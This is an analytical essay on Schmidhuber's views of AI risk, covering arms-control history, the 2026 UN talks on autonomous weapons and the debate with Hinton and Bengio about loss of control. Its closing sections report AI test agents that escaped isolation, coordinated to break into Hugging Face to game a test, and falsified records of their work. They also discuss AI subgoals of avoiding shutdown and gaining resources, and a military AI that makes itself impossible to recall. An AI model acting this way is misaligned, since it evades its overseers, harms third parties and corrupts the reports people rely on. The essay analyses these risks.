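States have sometimes agreed to do without a weapon. In 1995 the members of the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies depended on them, and the ban has largely held. Armies gave up little, because they had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy and could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. In the terms of the table, a state had little to gain by being the only one to arm.

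The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went much worse. It had no inspections, so a state could cheat for years with little reason to fear its rival's response. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built up a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and a Russian president admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible.

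Nuclear arms control shows that inspections can help countries disarm. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors verify this. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen by more than four-fifths since the 1980s, to about 12,000 warheads. But the United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

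Schmidhuber is wrong if he means that rivals can never stop an arms race, because the two superpowers reversed a much more dangerous one. But limits have worked best on weapons that armies didn't much want or that inspectors could count. Armies badly want AI weapons, and counting them would be very difficult, so his pessimism about them is reasonable.

### The UN talks in 2026

The 128 member states of the CCW met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that they agreed to keep talking until 2028, when a group of government experts will report back. In the meantime they will work on an "instrument", but their decision does not require it to be legally binding.

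The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and prevented formal negotiations all week. The United States, which had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. According to two EU diplomats, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

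Halfway through the conference, 98 other states supported a treaty, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed for negotiators to finish one within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for the same deadline, with support from the UN secretary-general and the Pope.

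Several of the states best able to build autonomous weapons resisted, as Schmidhuber would have predicted. But the voting rule mattered too. If all 98 supporters belong to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of its members, which would be enough to win a vote requiring a two-thirds majority.

Supporters could write a treaty somewhere else. Campaigners and friendly governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997, and more than 160 states joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. The trade in these mines almost disappeared. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty. They border a country that never gave up its mines, so one would expect from the table that they would arm.

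The big powers may find it easier to agree on narrower limits. In November 2024, a few days before BBVA published Schmidhuber's answers, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement has no inspections, and Russia is not part of it. But neither government had much to gain from giving that decision to a machine, so, as with the blinding lasers, they gave up little by making the promise and have little reason to break it.

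## Can human misuse be separated from AI acting on its own?

When Schmidhuber discusses misuse, he treats AI as a tool that people use against each other, but he doesn't expect AI to remain a tool. He has worked for more than thirty years on machines that decide for themselves what to do next, and he thinks the smartest AIs will do this.

### Machines that set their own goals

At the BBVA event, Schmidhuber contrasted AIs that "slavishly imitate" people with self-driven AIs, which invent their own experiments as babies do. He built a simple version of the self-driven kind in 1990 from two neural networks. One chooses actions, and the other predicts the results. The first earns a reward when the second is wrong, so it favors actions whose results the second can't yet predict. Once the second learns to predict a result, the reward stops and the first moves on to other actions. Schmidhuber calls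 this artificial curiosity.

Schmidhuber told the audience that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals will never be as smart as AIs that have it. So he can't reassure people who fear loss of control by telling everyone to build obedient tools, since he thinks those tools would be weaker.

The stronger ones are the machines he expects to leave for space. In the interview with 田, he said that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. He imagines societies of robots that mine raw materials, repair one another and build copies of themselves, first in the solar system and later across the galaxy, "in a way where humans cannot follow". He thinks companies will push for such machines because the owners will become very rich, so the market forces he trusts to keep AI useful would also produce machines that don't depend on customers.

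### Why he expects them to leave people alone

Schmidhuber gave his fullest reasons in The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). He said you should be afraid of somebody "when you share goals and have to fight for it", which is why people's worst enemies are other people. He expected AIs to want mostly things in space. They would find humans fascinating until they understood them, and after that they would be more interested in one another. As a comparison, he said that people are much smarter than frogs but have no desire to exterminate them, and there are still lots of frogs.

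His figure for sunlight supports him. AIs that left Earth alone would give up less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. A billionth of a $50,000 salary is a two-hundredth of a cent. But the AIs would still have to want to leave Earth alone. If machines surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would go dark unless they deliberately left a gap. They would also have to start on Earth, where they would need the same metals, power stations and launch sites as people.

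Schmidhuber's frog example is less reassuring than he intended. He conceded in the same interview that people have wiped out many species by accident, and about two in five amphibian species are now at risk of extinction, often because people have destroyed their habitat. Curiosity offers little protection either, because biologists dissect frogs to learn about them, and in his 1990 design curiosity ends when there is nothing left to learn.

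His rule about shared goals also has a gap, because two parties with different goals may need the same resource. A farmer who wants wheat and a city that wants drinking water can fight over the same river.

### Bringing up an AI

Schmidhuber's other reason for optimism is that people can educate AIs as they educate children. He told The Hindu that an AI can in principle learn anything that people can teach by demonstration, including values. Parents let children explore but punish them when they burn ants with a lens, and the children gradually adopt their parents' values. But he added that "we cannot prove or predict" that AIs will always do the right thing, especially if they are smarter than their parents. Einstein's parents couldn't have predicted what he would discover, or that others could use some of it for evil.

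The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who demands proof of safety before building anything, since no parent could give such proof about a child. It is a weaker answer to the person 田 described, who thinks there is no room for trial and error. Societies can rely on trial and error with children because one child who turns out badly can do only limited damage, and other adults are about as strong and clever as the child will ever be. No person could match an AI that is smarter than everyone else, and developers can copy that AI, along with its faults, thousands of times.

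Hinton has also used a family comparison, but he gives AI the role of parent, which Schmidhuber gives to people. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wanted developers to give AIs something like maternal instincts. If both men are right about how intelligent machines will become, people would be in the parents' role only briefly, and much would depend on what the AIs had learned by then.

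### How long is "currently"?

Schmidhuber has limited his reassurances to the near term. In July 2024 he said that AI "currently" posed no new existential threat. That November, he told the BBVA audience that AI that beats people at basically everything could still take "months, if not years".

His 2011 answer about extinction, "Low for the next few months", may have been a joke. It is also compatible with being very worried. Hinton puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. If the lower figure applies to 30 years and the risk is the same in every month, the chance for any six months is

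1 − 0.9^(6/360) ≈ 0.0018

or about 1 in 570. For 20 per cent it is about 1 in 270. Most people would call both of these low, so someone who held Hinton's view could have given Schmidhuber's answer.

Other answers in the *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* are more alarming. Asked whether an AI of about human level might improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days, he rated the probability "high for the next few decades". He also guessed that AI risks are less predictable than other existential risks. After predicting that users will give AIs conflicting goals, he said that the AIs will compete, and that physics and the supply of resources will determine which goals help them multiply. The survivors will then define what counts as good, and the people who chose the original goals will no longer have any say.

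### Hinton's case

Hinton said on the podcast The Diary of a CEO in June 2025 that people misusing AI accounted for most of the risks and all of the short-term ones. He listed separately the risk that a very intelligent AI decides it doesn't need people.

The subgoals Hinton fears could arise in any long and difficult task. An AI is more likely to finish if nobody switches it off and it controls more computers, money or equipment, and a capable system may work this out for itself. At the BBVA event, Schmidhuber described something similar, a robot that learns to find its charging station. In his example engineers build in the need to recharge, whereas Hinton fears that a clever system could discover such needs on its own.

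Hinton accepts that a clever enough AI would understand what people meant by an order. In an example reported by Ma, a moderately intelligent AI told to reduce carbon dioxide concludes that it should get rid of people, while a really smart one realises that people wanted a better world to live in. But an AI could understand what people want without caring about it, and Hinton says present systems mainly try to achieve the goal they have been given. He thinks even a benevolent AI would often take control away from people because that would be the easiest way to get things done.

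Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is a personal judgement. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called it "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Constantin also quotes him saying, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," so the bus comparison supports caution even if his number is several times too high.

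### The warnings of September 2026 and the question of motives

Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also discuss the two dangers together. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September, names three global threats: catastrophic misuse, for example by terrorists, the concentration of power, and loss of control. Bengio wants governments to license the most powerful AI systems, and developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train or release it. He also rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, calling the race "the product of choices". Schmidhuber makes much the same claim about states as the companies make about themselves.

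Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, listed loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption as risks of AI, and called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on these risks could keep up. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, Amodei warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. That would be March 2027, so people will soon be able to judge this part of his warning.

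Schmidhuber had already questioned the motives behind such warnings in 2023. The programme's description of the episode *Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber* quotes his remark about attention-seekers, which gives his opinion of some of the letter writers without naming any.

Michael I. Jordan goes further, telling Cerf that the calls for a slowdown are "theater" and that AI companies want attention and protection from criticism before they sell shares to the public. A company that misses its targets could then tell shareholders it was busy saving humanity. He is less critical of Bengio, who he says works directly on safety.

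Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible people warning of AI risk in 2023 and 2024 became the most prominent, often through sensationalist social media accounts, and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. So he and Schmidhuber agree that some of the warnings were overblown.

Jordan's suspicion is a good reason to check what companies say about their own products. It applies less well to Hinton, who left Google before he started warning people. It also doesn't show that anyone is wrong, since someone who wants attention may still be describing a real danger. Bengio told the Security Council that he understood why people suspected a marketing stunt, but said many independent experts had validated the recent reports of AI agents misbehaving.

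### When an army delegates

Human misuse and AI acting on its own are hardest to separate in military AI. Suppose a general orders an AI system to hold a bridge. The system works out that the enemy is coordinating by radio and jams every frequency in the area, including the one the general later uses to try to call off the fighting. This is misuse because the general chose to use AI against other people, but the jamming also made the system impossible to recall, which nobody intended. An army that delegates decisions to AI therefore needs remedies for both dangers.

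This is more likely if Schmidhuber's own claims are right. If self-driven AIs are the smartest and no big power will hold back, armies will want them. A cautious general might prefer a system that always waits for orders, but would have to expect the enemy's system to be smarter and faster.

Outsiders may also struggle to tell what happened. A government could pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction, or a real malfunction could look like an attack and provoke retaliation.

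### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

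Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt was working for it under contract. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and let the company remove non-public information from the account. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI to read it, and they say the AI was often unreliable. Their conclusion about the motive is therefore less certain than the fact that the attack happened. The Decoder reports that OpenAI at first said the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test.

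The case doesn't fit "humans against humans", because nobody ordered the attack and OpenAI didn't want to harm Hugging Face. But people built the agents, asked them to hack things and failed to isolate them properly. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Jordan blames bad engineering, and says chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. On this reading, the break-in was an industrial accident, and the remedy is to hold the company responsible. Schmidhuber could easily accept that, although an accident isn't misuse either.

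The reading that favours Hinton and Bengio rests on how the agents pursued their goal. People wanted them to pass the test, but the agents themselves came up with the subgoal of breaking into another company. They recognised that this was outside their assignment and joined in anyway, so they had not misunderstood it. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7 per cent of the records that the investigators checked contained some small falsification. Their behaviour meets the first half of the definition of loss of control, which is harm from an aim that no person gave the system. The case for the second half is weaker, because the attack died down after many of the agents' runs ended.

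Schmidhuber's reasons for staying calm don't help much here. He expects self-driven AIs to head for the asteroid belt, but these agents were working on a task people had given them, and their target was on a computer on Earth. In 2017 he argued that AI systems are "under control" in the sense that engineers can trace what went wrong afterwards, whereas people often lie about it. Investigators traced much of what happened in July, but some of the agents had tampered with the evidence.

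### What would tell the two readings apart

If bad engineering was the cause, such incidents should become rare once companies give their agents tasks that can be done, isolate them properly and stop rewarding them for cheating. Ma reports that OpenAI disclosed more hacks in September, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. This counts somewhat against the engineering explanation, but the new safeguards may have been poor.

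Comparing agents from different companies would also help. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. If agents trained in very different ways all deceive people and break out of their tests, the tendency is probably general. If only particular kinds of training produce it, developers can change the training, and Schmidhuber's hope of educating AIs well becomes much more realistic. METR wants investigators to find out what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives.

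The clearest evidence for loss of control would be agents that keep going after people tell them to stop, or that hide copies of themselves when no test score is at stake. Evidence that a person had secretly steered the agents would instead indicate ordinary misuse. In October, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists asked for an international body to record every escape from containment by an AI model that can hack. Such a record would make it much easier to see which of the two is becoming more common.
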